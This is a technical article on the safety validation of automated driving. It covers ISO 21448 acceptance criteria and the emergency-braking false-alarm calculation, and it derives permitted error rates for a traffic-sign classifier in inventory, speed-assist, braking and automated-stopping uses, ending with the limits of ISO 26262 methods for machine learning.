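The descriptions of GAMAB and positive risk balance broadly follow *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), although that paper describes GAMAB more strictly, as a requirement to exceed the existing level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that all four principles need a benchmark and that the developer has to document its source.

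The principles can give different verdicts on the same product. Suppose cars driven by people injure 100 people per billion kilometres, automated cars already on the market injure 40, and a new automated car injures 60. The new car has a positive risk balance but fails GAMAB. Now suppose an inexpensive second camera would reduce the new car's injuries from 60 to 30. ALARP requires the camera, even though the car is already safer than a human driver. A developer could also take every practicable measure and still have a car more dangerous than a human driver, so ALARP needs an upper limit from another source.

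Unlike positive risk balance, MEM uses a benchmark that does not depend on how well people drive. In a country with very dangerous traffic, an automated car could easily achieve a positive risk balance and still add more to the death rate than MEM allows.

Positive risk balance has attracted the most attention for automated driving, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), but it is difficult to apply. Koopman and Widen consider it problematic as the only criterion, partly because a comparable baseline for human driving is hard to establish. One reason, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), is that automated vehicles may behave differently from human drivers and so get into situations that human driving data does not reflect.

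Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. An automated car might injure far fewer car occupants but more wheelchair users, because its training images contained few wheelchairs. To guard against this, ISO 21448 requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users", as quoted by Putze and colleagues. A positive balance therefore does not make a known unreasonable risk to wheelchair users acceptable, although it could still hide one that nobody has noticed.

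Developers can apply several criteria to the same system. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that these may use different measures, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general balance of risk, which makes them difficult to compare with the system's actual risk. How to weigh different kinds of risk against each other is disputed, and the paper cites a discussion of this by the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. If a developer commits to several criteria, the product has to meet the strictest one for each hazard.

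### A permitted false-alarm rate for emergency braking

A validation target is a testable form of the acceptance criterion, such as a distance that test cars must drive without hazardous behaviour. ISO's 2019 edition defined neither term and covered validation targets in the clause where the 2022 edition covers acceptance criteria. The 2022 edition separates the limit from the method of testing it, and ISO notes that one criterion may need several targets.

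Annex B of the 2019 edition gave an example of how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency braking. The corresponding material is in Annex C of the 2022 edition. According to Betschinske and colleagues, section C.2.2 derives the limit on this rate and section C.3 derives the test distance.

The example starts from the rule that an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find the human rate, the developer divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by that year's number of rear-end collisions. The US road safety agency NHTSA gives nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes for 2019. With an assumed 5.5 trillion kilometres of driving, that is one crash per 2.5 million kilometres. The annex recommends a high estimate for the distance and a low one for the collisions, because both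 make the limit stricter. The developer can also add a safety factor, and a factor of 2 would permit only one unintended braking per 5 million kilometres.

Betschinske and colleagues interpret the rule as requiring a positive risk balance, meaning that emergency braking should not cause more rear-end collisions than it prevents. They point out that the rule neglects the collisions such systems cannot prevent. If a system prevents only half of all rear-end collisions, it causes as many as it prevents once it causes one per 5 million kilometres. The original limit of one per 2.5 million kilometres would let it cause twice as many as it prevents.

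For the test distance, the annex assumes that unintended brakings occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The developer also chooses the acceptable probability, α, that a system worse than the limit passes by luck. With A as the permitted rate, the distance to drive without a single unintended braking is

distance = −ln(α) / A

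For α = 5% and a limit of one unwarranted braking event per 2.5 million kilometres, the result is about 7.5 million kilometres. Over that distance, a system exactly at the limit would have three such events on average and only a 5% chance of having none.

Good systems can also fail this test. One with half the permitted rate would average 1.5 unintended brakings over the test distance and would pass only 22% of the time. After a failure, the developer may not extend the drive until the average looks acceptable, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. The developer has to start a new test from zero, if necessary with a modified system.

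The calculation so far treats every unintended braking as a collision, although most would probably end harmlessly. The annex therefore shows how to derive a permitted rate for the behaviour itself:

permitted rate of harm = permitted rate of the behaviour × P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severity)

Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of unintended brakings, and the driver behind fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases. Every collision counts towards the criterion, so the severity term is 1. One unintended braking in 50 then leads to a collision, so the permitted rate of unintended braking rises to one per 50,000 kilometres and the test distance falls to 150,000 kilometres.

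Putze and colleagues raise three objections to this step. Each probability should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain, but the formula conditions it only on the preceding link. Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, so their contributions have to be added. The annex also assumes the probabilities are known from field data, although they can depend on the system under test. For instance, an automated car that prefers motorways follows lorries more often than one that avoids them. Because of these problems, a system could pass the 150,000-kilometre test and still cause three times the permitted number of collisions, for example if drivers fail to avoid the collision in 30% of cases instead of 10%.

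*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a large road test of a learned emergency braking function. For the first 10 million kilometres, the function ran in shadow mode, recording when it would have braked without actuating the brakes. Specialists reviewed every recorded event, and a second check confirmed whether the braking would have been justified. This can reveal false alarms without endangering the drivers behind. But the paper measures the ratio of justified to false activations. A ratio of nine to one could mean one false alarm or a thousand over the same distance, so a developer who follows the annex also has to report the number of false alarms.

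### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers cannot test against conditions that have not occurred to them. ISO 21448 deals with this uncertainty by sorting scenarios according to whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

This uncertainty is about what the developers know, and a classifier's confidence score does not measure it. The score for a sign may be 99% in conditions that no engineer has considered, and low in a scenario that they have tested many times.

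Engineers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. Suppose a test car brakes for a sign beyond a crest, a situation nobody had anticipated. The discovery moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The engineers then modify the function, perhaps by requiring confirmation from the radar, and if the car no longer brakes there, the scenario moves to Area 1. To find more unknown scenarios, they can vary the parameters of known ones systematically or at random, and drive long distances on real roads.

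Reichenbächer and colleagues emphasize that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose Area 2 contains 200 scenarios that each cause hazardous behaviour once per 100 million kilometres, and one that causes it once per 100,000 kilometres. Together, the 200 cause two hazardous behaviours per million kilometres, while the other one causes ten. A team that fixed all 200 but not the other one would leave most of the risk in place, unless the 200 cause much more severe harm.

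Developers have to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly. They cannot do this for unknown ones (Area 3), so they have to show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough. A test such as the 7.5 million kilometres without unintended braking can help show this, because any scenario on the route can cause a failure, even one nobody has described. The test provides little evidence about scenarios that do not occur on the route. The standard acknowledges that specifications can have gaps, but Koopman and Widen note that it assumes developers can make specifications complete enough before release.

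*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that data, more than written instructions, determine how learned components behave. This puts four assumptions behind the standard's method in doubt. The search for triggering conditions assumes that engineers can describe the conditions in which a component fails, but nobody wrote the rules by which a learned component decides. Validation targets assume that the tests represent later use, but a learned component may respond differently to conditions that were rare or absent in testing. The annex permits lower targets for redundant channels on the assumption that they rarely fail together, but components trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The fourth assumption is that modifying a function to remove one hazardous scenario leaves the rest intact, but retraining can change a component's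 answers to inputs that it previously handled correctly.

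## Turning accepted risk into permitted error rates: one classifier in four uses

An acceptance criterion limits harm, for example to one injury in so many hours of driving, but the people who train a classifier need a limit on its errors. Kaushik Madala, a functional safety engineer interviewed in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, calls the step from one to the other "still an open question". The basic arithmetic is short, however, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the numbers to put into it:

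rate of harm = demand rate × error rate × P(the error matters) × P(nobody corrects it)

The demand rate is how often the component has to give an answer, such as the number of stop signs a car passes in an hour. The error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong in the way under study. An error matters if it happens where it could hurt someone. The last factor is the chance that the driver, other road users and the other parts of the car all fail to prevent the harm. Putze and colleagues made two corrections to the similar formula for emergency braking, and both apply here. Each probability must be conditional on everything before it, and if several kinds of error lead to the same harm, their contributions add up.

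The engineer finds the permitted error rate by dividing the accepted rate of harm by the other three factors. These factors differ so much between uses that the same classifier can be far better than necessary in one use and have an error rate thousands of times too high in another. In the four uses below, the classifier identifies the sign correctly in 95% of encounters, where an encounter is one drive past one sign. Inputs without a named source are illustrative.

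### Inventory: 5,000 wrong entries

The road agency surveys 100,000 signs, so the classifier's 5% error rate produces 5,000 wrong entries before review. Suppose each wrong entry costs the agency an average of €20 in clerks' time and wasted trips, or €100,000 for the whole survey. A classifier that is 98% accurate would leave 2,000 wrong entries and save €60,000. The agency should buy it if it costs less than that, and can otherwise accept the 5% error rate.

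This reasoning is sound only for entries that cannot endanger drivers if they are wrong. If 3,000 of the signs are stop signs and the classifier does as well on them as on the rest, 150 of those entries will be wrong. A person who compares each stop sign in the previous inventory with the new footage, at 30 seconds per sign, can check all 3,000 in 25 hours. The agency can keep the classifier and pay for those 25 hours, which costs much less than developing a classifier that needs no check.

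### Speed-limit display and warning: a legal minimum of 90%

In the second use, the classifier reads speed-limit signs for the driver. This is one of the few uses for which the law sets a minimum accuracy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car's speed down. As amended in 2023, the regulation requires the system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance of a test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban, non-urban, and motorways and similar roads).

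The test drive is 400 km long, with at least a quarter of the distance on each type of road and at least 15% in darkness. The 90% applies to the whole system, which may use a map as well as a camera, so a weaker classifier may be enough.

A score based on distance is not comparable with a score based on encounters, because a misread sign leaves the system wrong until something corrects it. Suppose there are 200 speed-limit signs on the route and the classifier misreads ten, which is the expected 5%. The test result then depends on which ten they are:

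| The ten misread signs | Distance with a wrong limit | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each governs 2 km, the average | 20 km | 95% | Pass |
| Each governs 5 km of country road | 50 km | 87.5% | Fail |
| Each governs 500 m of roadworks | 5 km | 98.75% | Pass |

The best score comes from misreading the signs at roadworks, where people may be working beside the traffic. The score also treats reading a limit as 20 km/h too high the same as reading it as 20 km/h too low, although only the first error encourages speeding.

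A second test partly closes this gap. The testing body sets up at least three different numerical signs that are not in the car's map, and the system must show each correct limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. The reason given in the regulation is temporary signs at roadworks. One error fails the system, but with only three signs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time reads them all correctly in 86% of attempts, and one that is right only 80% of the time still does so in about half.

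Both requirements apply only in favourable conditions. The signs must meet national standards and be free of significant damage, snow, dirt and foliage. The camera must have a clear view of each sign for at least a second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. A system that meets the 90% requirement may therefore be wrong more than 10% of the time on an ordinary winter commute.

The figure is tolerable because a driver can correct the error before it causes harm. The user instructions must state that the driver remains responsible for obeying the actual limit, and the driver can switch the system off until the next start. If the system controls speed, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. This override matters most when the system reads a limit that is too low. Suppose a car on a motorway at 130 km/h reads a 30 km/h sign from a work site beside the road.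 The regulation lets the speed control decelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², which would bring it down to 30 km/h in about nine seconds. An alert driver notices the car slowing and presses the pedal long before then.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to report how much drivers keep to the displayed limit and how much they override it, starting in July 2024 and at least every six months for two years. These figures cannot directly supply the last factor of the formula, because they do not distinguish drivers who override the system to correct a wrong limit from those who want to drive faster.

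### Emergency braking: 99.99% right and 3.6 false alarms an hour

In the third use, emergency braking relies on the classifier to tell road signs from obstacles in the car's path. The classifier answers ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Its per-encounter figure of 95% can't be used to estimate false alarms, because nearly all of these answers concern a clear road. The engineer needs a separate figure, so suppose that one answer in 10,000 wrongly reports an obstacle. This makes 3.6 false alarms an hour, although the classifier is right 99.99% of the time.

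At an average of 50 km/h, the car would brake without cause once every 14 km. The limit in the previous section's worked example for emergency braking was one such event per 50,000 km, so this rate is 3,600 times too high. Only the driver behind can prevent a collision, because the car's own driver can do little in time. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening and press the accelerator, the car will already have lost 43 km/h.

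Developers reduce false alarms by requiring them to persist. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a simplified emergency braking system for research. It acts on a predicted collision only if the prediction appears in consecutive frames for more than 0.3 seconds. A comparable rule for the sign classifier would require about four false alarms in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the errors in successive frames are independent:

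- If they are independent, the chance of four in a row is 0.0001⁴, and the car brakes without cause about once in 280 billion hours.
- If they come in runs of ten, perhaps because a sign beyond a crest looks like a lorry for a whole second, there are 0.36 runs an hour. The rule stops none of them, and the car brakes without cause about once in three hours.

The false-alarm rate per answer is the same in both cases, but the second is much closer to how cameras and classifiers work. UL Solutions quotes Madala's observation that developers can make a learned model deterministic, in which case a model that mislabels an input gives the same wrong label every time it receives that input. Successive frames of one sign are almost the same input, so a permitted rate per frame is nearly useless without data on how long errors last. The rule also delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.3 seconds, in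 which time a car at 80 km/h travels nearly seven metres.

#### Which brakings count as false

Counting false alarms requires a definition of one, and Betschinske and Peters find three in the literature. Under the first, braking is justified if the driver would expect it. Under the second, it is justified if the situation was dangerous enough by some measure, though no measure is generally accepted. Under the third, it is justified only if a collision would otherwise have happened. Suppose a driver heads for a signboard in the lane, intending to steer around it at the last moment, and the car brakes. This is a false alarm under the first and third definitions, but under the second, a measure based on the time left before impact might well count the braking as justified.

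Test engineers often leave such decisions to people who watch the recordings. These reviewers disagree with each other, and they can also be misled. If the system brakes for a nonexistent object while the traffic looks dangerous, a reviewer who cannot see which object triggered the braking may mark the braking as correct.

Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed rule, based on outcome, for deciding whether a braking was false. They take the path the car drove, replace its recorded speed with the speed it would have had if the driver had not reacted, and check whether it would have hit the other road user, whose recorded movement they leave unchanged. If there would have been no collision, the braking counts as false. They designed the rule so that any mistakes should count justified brakings as false, which makes the system look worse than it is. The rule depends on the other road user moving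 the same way regardless of the car, which is reasonable to assume over the few seconds involved but not certain.

Their test data also show how strongly demand depends on the type of road. They ran the simplified system on traffic that drones had filmed from above, and counted how often it would have braked, rightly or wrongly:

| Place | Distance driven by cars | Brakings | Distance per braking |
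|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | no braking |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | about 1,480 km |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | about 17 km |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | about 3.6 km |

The counts exclude cases in which a road user left the filmed area too early to judge. The system was deliberately crude, so the absolute numbers don't show how cars on sale would perform. Even so, the numbers for an intersection and a motorway exit differ by a factor of about 400. A manufacturer that collects its test kilometres mainly on motorways will find few false alarms, however good or bad the classifier is.

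#### What the regulations test

The European Union has required emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024, and the United States has adopted a requirement for 2029. Neither the international rules on false braking adopted in 2021 nor the US rule sets a permitted rate for it.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2021) requires manufacturers to design the system to minimize false warnings and avoid braking when no collision is imminent. They must explain how the system handles four situations and supply evidence from simulations, a test track or real roads. The testing body can ask for a demonstration. In the first situation, the car turns at an intersection in front of a waiting oncoming vehicle. In the second, the vehicle ahead turns off. In the third, the car enters a tight bend with a stationary vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle just outside the guard rail. In the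 fourth, which resembles the signboard example, a roadworks sign stands in the middle of the lane, and the driver approaches at 40 km/h and starts to steer around it no more than 4.2 seconds before reaching it.

The four situations replaced an earlier set. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the earlier set came from the rules for heavy vehicles on highways. Nobody had verified that those earlier situations suited light vehicles in towns.

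The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has two track tests for false braking. At 80 km/h, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks in one test, and between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart in the other. Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake. The system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration in either case, so gentler false braking is allowed. The rule applies to most vehicles built from 1 September 2029. *FMVSS 127* (Hulshof, 2026), a white paper from a maker of test equipment, reports that the rule was under challenge in a federal appeals court in early 2026, with the deadline unchanged.

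These tests find systems that react to a particular object, but they cannot find a high rate of false alarms from other causes. Each US run starts about five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap, enough time for 50 outputs from the sign classifier. If false alarms are scattered at random, a car that brakes without cause 3.6 times an hour would do so in only 0.5% of runs, so it would pass almost every time. The test conditions also exclude overhead signs and bridges, so the rule does not test for the error that matters most in a sign classifier used for braking.

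Drivers have meanwhile reported false braking on the road. According to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), a session report from the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle regulations, France said in September 2025 that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. France also referred to a fatal crash in Paris. The carmakers' representative replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and questioned whether the regulation was the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city. The reports are a reason to investigate, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the session report does not state how many cars and kilometres they came from or how many of the brakings were false. In January 2026, Germany and Japan proposed an informal group to revise Regulation 152, and the responsible UN working party approved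 the proposal, according to UNECE's *AEBS* (2026).

The original text of the regulation gives another reason to limit false alarms. According to the United Nations, false warnings and false braking should not be so frequent that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. A developer who makes the classifier more sensitive so that it misses fewer obstacles can therefore end up preventing fewer collisions, because a system that is switched off detects nothing.

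### Automated stopping at stop signs: 2,500 times too many misses

In the fourth use, the car recognizes stop signs and stops on its own, and nobody in it is expected to watch the road. Suppose it passes five stop signs an hour and misses 5% of them. At one missed sign in 100, it meets crossing traffic. In one such conflict in ten, nobody manages to avoid the collision, and someone is injured. The formula gives

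5 per hour × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00025 injuries per hour

or 2.5 injuries in 10,000 hours. Suppose the acceptance criterion is one injury in 10 million hours from this cause. The classifier then causes 2,500 times too many injuries, and dividing 5% by 2,500 gives a permitted miss rate of 2 in 100,000, or one stop sign in 50,000.

Even good classifiers have published error rates far above the permitted rate. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) gives 99.66% as the best test accuracy at the time on a widely used set of German sign images. If a classifier missed the other 0.34% as stop signs in traffic, its error rate would be 170 times the permitted rate. The comparison is rough because the test uses small images already cropped around the sign, so it measures confusions between sign types and leaves out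 signs that a detector fails to find.

The permitted rate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The table changes one of them at a time:

| Assumption changed | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| The car passes 1 stop sign an hour, not 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The car passes 20 stop signs an hour | 1 in 200,000 |
| There is crossing traffic at 1 missed sign in 10, not 1 in 100 | 1 in 500,000 |
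| 1 conflict in 2 ends in injury, not 1 in 10 | 1 in 250,000 |
| The limit is 1 injury in 1 million hours, not 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| A driver corrects 9 misses in 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A driver corrects 99 misses in 100 | 1 in 500 |

If the car meets 20 stop signs an hour, crossing traffic is frequent and conflicts are severe, it may miss only one sign in 10 million. A suburb with a stop sign at every corner can have nearly that many signs, and a busy road through it can bring nearly that much crossing traffic. A single permitted rate for a whole country would be too strict in some places and much too lax in others. The developer can set the rate for the worst area in which the function may operate, or restrict the function to areas where the classifier is good enough.

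An engineer can sometimes reach a firm conclusion from uncertain inputs by giving every factor its most favourable defensible value. If the classifier still fails, it is unfit for the use, and more accurate traffic data would not change that. With one stop sign an hour and the other traffic figures unchanged, the permitted rate is one in 10,000, so a classifier that misses 5% of signs misses 500 times too many. To show that a classifier is good enough, the engineer has to use the least favourable defensible values instead. Different teams can work on the traffic factors, which can come from road statistics and observation, and the error rate, which can come from tests of the classifier. But both must describe the same conditions, so an error rate from daytime images does not belong in the same formula as crossing traffic counted over the whole day.

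### What a supervising driver is worth

The last two rows of the table show why carmakers like to count on a driver. A driver who corrects 99 of every 100 misses makes the permitted rate 100 times higher. The 5% classifier would still miss 25 times as many stop signs as permitted. To make it acceptable, the driver would have to correct all but one of every 2,500 misses.

No regulation supplies such a number. The United Nations rules on driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, state that such systems cannot handle every situation and require the driver to be in control at all times, but they do not show how often drivers fulfil this duty. The 2018 crash in Tempe happened while the operator of the test car was looking towards her phone instead of supervising.

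Even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene, because the car gives no warning when it misses a stop sign. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² starts to brake 32 metres before the stop line. If the driver waits until that point, then takes 1.5 seconds to notice that the car is not braking and to apply the brakes, 11 metres are left. Stopping in that distance takes about 8.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. To be safe, the driver would have to brake before knowing whether the car would, and having to do that at every stop sign would make the function useless.

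How well a driver supervises the car can also depend on how well the classifier performs. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of stop signs and the car passes five signs an hour, so the driver sees a miss every four hours on average. This driver stays alert and corrects 99% of the misses. The developers then reduce the miss rate to 0.5%. The driver now sees a miss only every 40 hours, begins to trust the car and corrects 90%. The number of injuries stays the same, because the classifier misses a tenth as many signs but the driver fails to correct 10% of the misses instead of 1%. An engineer who combined the 99% from a trial of the old version with the 0.5% from a test of the new one would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

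In an example from ISO, a car with Level 2 highway assistance uses a camera to monitor the driver and issues a warning when the driver's attention wanders. Harm occurs only if three things coincide: a condition that makes the car steer wrongly, an inattentive driver, and a second condition that prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. Multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the risk, because both conditions can have the same cause. If drivers are inattentive 10% of the time and the camera misses 5% of those cases, multiplying gives 0.5% of steering errors uncorrected. But low sun can dazzle the camera that reads the road and also make drivers put on sunglasses that hide their eyes from the driver camera. If the driver camera then misses 40% of cases, 4% of errors go uncorrected, eight times as many, in the conditions where the car makes the most errors.

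A developer who relies on supervision therefore has to measure it with ordinary drivers, in the actual car, and at the error rate the car will have on the road. Each major improvement to the classifier is a reason to measure supervision again.

### Why mean accuracy ranks classifiers badly

Developers usually choose between versions of a classifier by comparing their accuracy on the same test set. This can lead them to choose the more dangerous one. Suppose two versions process the same 10,000 signs, of which 200 are stop signs:

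| | Version D | Version E |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Stop signs missed | 2 | 20 |
| Other signs reported as stop signs | 30 | 5 |
| Other confusions | 468 | 175 |

Version E is more accurate overall than version D but misses ten times as many stop signs. A safety-weighted measure weights each error by the harm it can do and adds up the weights. If a missed stop sign weighs 1,000, a false one 100 and any other confusion 1, version D scores 5,468 and version E 20,675, where lower is better. If the cars instead drive on fast roads with dense traffic, where stopping unexpectedly for a false sign is as dangerous as missing a real one, both errors weigh 1,000. Version D then scores 32,468 and version E 25,175, so version E is better for that use.

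The choice of weights can therefore decide the result, and a developer who invents them gains little over using plain accuracy. The weights should be based on the severity of the harm and the last two factors of the formula, which are the chance that an error matters and the chance that nobody corrects it. This makes them specific to one use, so weights made for automated stopping would mislead an agency that wants an inventory.

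An average can also hide poor performance on some groups within a class. In Madala's example, a pedestrian detector with an average of 95% may do better or worse for people of certain ages or in certain clothes. He wants measures that account for such attributes and for driving conditions. He also warns against leaving out cases because they ought not to occur. He reports that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. Under the formula, a rare encounter can still require a strict error rate if an error is likely to kill.

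A model that often mistakes a minor sign for an important one may be a problem, which is partly why Maletzky and colleagues kept signs such as the one for animal-drawn vehicles in their experiments. They trained 108 models on computer-generated images of 24 types of sign, using current Austrian, proposed Austrian or German pictograms. The models did poorly on designs absent from their training, although people recognize the small differences between neighbouring countries at a glance. A classifier's error rate for a sign can therefore rise at a border, or when an authority modernizes its pictograms, while its accuracy on the developer's test set stays the same.

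The classifier must also recognize a stop sign from far enough away for the car to stop. With half a second for processing followed by comfortable braking, that distance is about 39 metres at 50 km/h and 93 metres at 80 km/h. If a camera spreads 2,000 pixels over a 60-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 37 pixels across at 39 metres and 15 at 93 metres. Tabernik and Skočaj ignored signs smaller than 30 pixels, so their inventory results would cover the stop at 50 km/h but not the one at 80 km/h. Madala mentions that speed can also affect the image, with some cameras' pictures blurring slightly at 60 mph, and recommends checking whether the model still detects objects as well as it does at lower speeds.

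A miss rate measured on single frames is as ambiguous as a false-alarm rate. Suppose the camera records 30 frames of each stop sign before the car has to brake, and the classifier misses the sign in 5% of frames. If it misses one or two frames of each sign, the car always stops. If it misses 5% of signs in every frame and recognizes the rest in every frame, the car drives through one stop sign in 20. To check a permitted rate of one miss in 50,000 encounters, the test has to count whole encounters and score each by whether the classifier recognized the sign in time.

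Developers can avoid choosing weights by hand if they include the rest of the driving software in the measurement. They run the planner, the program that decides how the car steers and brakes, twice on the same recording, once with the classifier's outputs and once with the correct labels. An error counts only if it changes what the car would do, so confusing two parking signs doesn't count, but recognizing a stop sign ten metres too late does, because the car brakes harder. The rule from Betschinske and Peters also checks whether the predicted collision would have happened. But a planner-based result applies only to the planner used to produce it. If the next version starts using parking signs to look for a space, errors that used to be harmless will count, and the developers will have to repeat the measurement even if the classifier hasn't changed.

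## Specifying the component and finding the conditions in which it fails

A limit of one missed stop sign in 50,000 is useful only if everyone agrees on what a stop sign is. The sign that folds out from the side of an American school bus counts, and one printed on an advertisement does not, but people could disagree about a sign that a storm has twisted halfway round. In conventional development, engineers settle such cases in a written specification before anyone writes code. Many of the checks in ISO 26262 then compare the code with that specification.

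### How engineers specify and check rule-based software

A program that warns drivers when they speed might be required to sound the warning once the measured speed has exceeded the limit by more than 3 km/h for one second. Engineers derive this requirement from a goal for the whole vehicle, divide it among units of code, such as a timer and a comparison, and then review and test each unit against its part of the requirement. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

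According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018) in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ISO 26262 is based on the principle that the remaining risk from software failures becomes acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. The standard therefore prescribes methods for each ASIL and does not require a measured error rate. On their reading, every failed test is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can remove any error they know about. A classifier that still misclassifies 5% of its test images when development ends does not fit this scheme.

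For hazards covered by ISO 21448, engineers also list triggering conditions, which are conditions that could cause errors in each sensor or algorithm, such as glare, fog or an unusual sign. They then decide whether the vehicle's response would be acceptable. The method works well where they understand the cause. For example, low sun saturates a camera's pixels, and an engineer can calculate the sun angles at which this happens.

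### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

Some concepts a vehicle needs are human categories, which people learn partly from examples. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that such categories may be impossible to specify completely, and that learned components may be needed for this reason.

Salay and Czarnecki give a partial definition of "pedestrian". Their sufficient condition is that an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. Anything that meets it is certainly a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is hidden behind a parked car. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, though an adult with a child on their shoulders can be taller. The classifier is needed for the objects these conditions leave undecided,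 which meet the second but not the first and include litter bins and dogs as well as wheelchair users.

The sufficient condition is also hard to check. A camera outputs pixels, so a program would first have to find the legs and the torso. "Leg" is no easier to define than "pedestrian", and a long coat can hide both legs.

A training set cannot replace a specification, which covers every possible input. The training set contains only some of the possible images, and nobody can guarantee that they represent the rest.

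A stop sign is easier to specify because the law sets its shape, colours and lettering. But the law describes a new sign seen from the front, and the classifier has to recognize one that is faded, tilted or half covered by a branch.

### Five problems with verification

ISO/IEC lists the obstacles in clause 9.2 of TR 5469. The left column gives the headings from the draft of September 2023, and the illustrations on the right are not from the report:

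| Problem | Illustration for a sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Non-existence of an a priori specification | No document defines every image that shows a stop sign |
| Non-separability of particular system behaviour | No part of the model deals only with snow-covered signs |
| Limitation of test coverage | A million test images are a tiny share of those a camera could take |
| Non-predictable nature | Nobody can tell the answer to a new image without running the model |
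| Drifts and long-term risk mitigations | An authority changes its pictograms after the car is on sale |

Non-separability prevents engineers from tracing a hazard to a specific part of a trained model. An engineer who doubts the timer in the speed warning can inspect it, but a classifier that does badly in snow has no separate unit to inspect. Researchers can sometimes find structure inside a trained model, but Salay and colleagues point out that this structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the model on slightly different data, so an earlier inspection may no longer apply. They therefore advise against end-to-end learning, in which one model turns camera images directly into steering commands, and would confine learned software to single components within a conventional design.

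#### Errors that match no condition

The list of triggering conditions also has a gap, because engineers can't trace every failure to a general condition. Suppose a classifier misses 40 of 20,000 stop signs in a test. Engineers examine all 40 and find snow on 12, low sun behind 9 and branches in front of 6. The other 13 are clean, well lit and much like thousands of signs that the classifier recognized. The engineers can add snow, low sun and branches to the list, but for each of the remaining 13 they could list only the exact image, which will never occur again.

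Even if the developers fixed every miss with a known cause, the classifier would still miss these 13 signs in 20,000. That is more than 30 times the permitted rate of one in 50,000, so a complete list of the conditions they can name would not make the classifier acceptable.

More data may fix a failure, depending on its cause. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, separate limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from the "nature" of neural networks. Developers can often repair the first kind with better data. The second kind is built into the method, and may include the way small, deliberately chosen edits to an image can change a network's answer.

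A component can also give correct results by relying on a feature that may be absent in use. If every stop sign in the training images stands beside a white stop line, the classifier may learn to respond to the line. It will then pass any test with similar images but fail at a junction where the line has worn off. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a new requirement to check why each test passed or failed, although they admit that this depends on being able to interpret the model.

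### How many of the software methods in ISO 26262 still apply

Part 6 of ISO 26262 recommends methods for developing and checking software. Salay and colleagues counted 75 in the 2011 edition and assessed the 34 that apply to single units of software. About 40% of the 34 don't apply to learned components. One example is the rule against using a variable name more than once, which has no counterpart in a trained network. Other methods apply directly, such as testing with boundary values, and some need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step.

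A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. The difference is eight, which is also the number of coding guidelines on their list, so the earlier count probably left those out. This time they calculated what share of the verification and testing methods survives each of two obstacles: a missing specification, and a model that people cannot interpret. Highly recommended methods count double:

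| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the model can be interpreted | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but the model cannot be interpreted | 26% | 97% |

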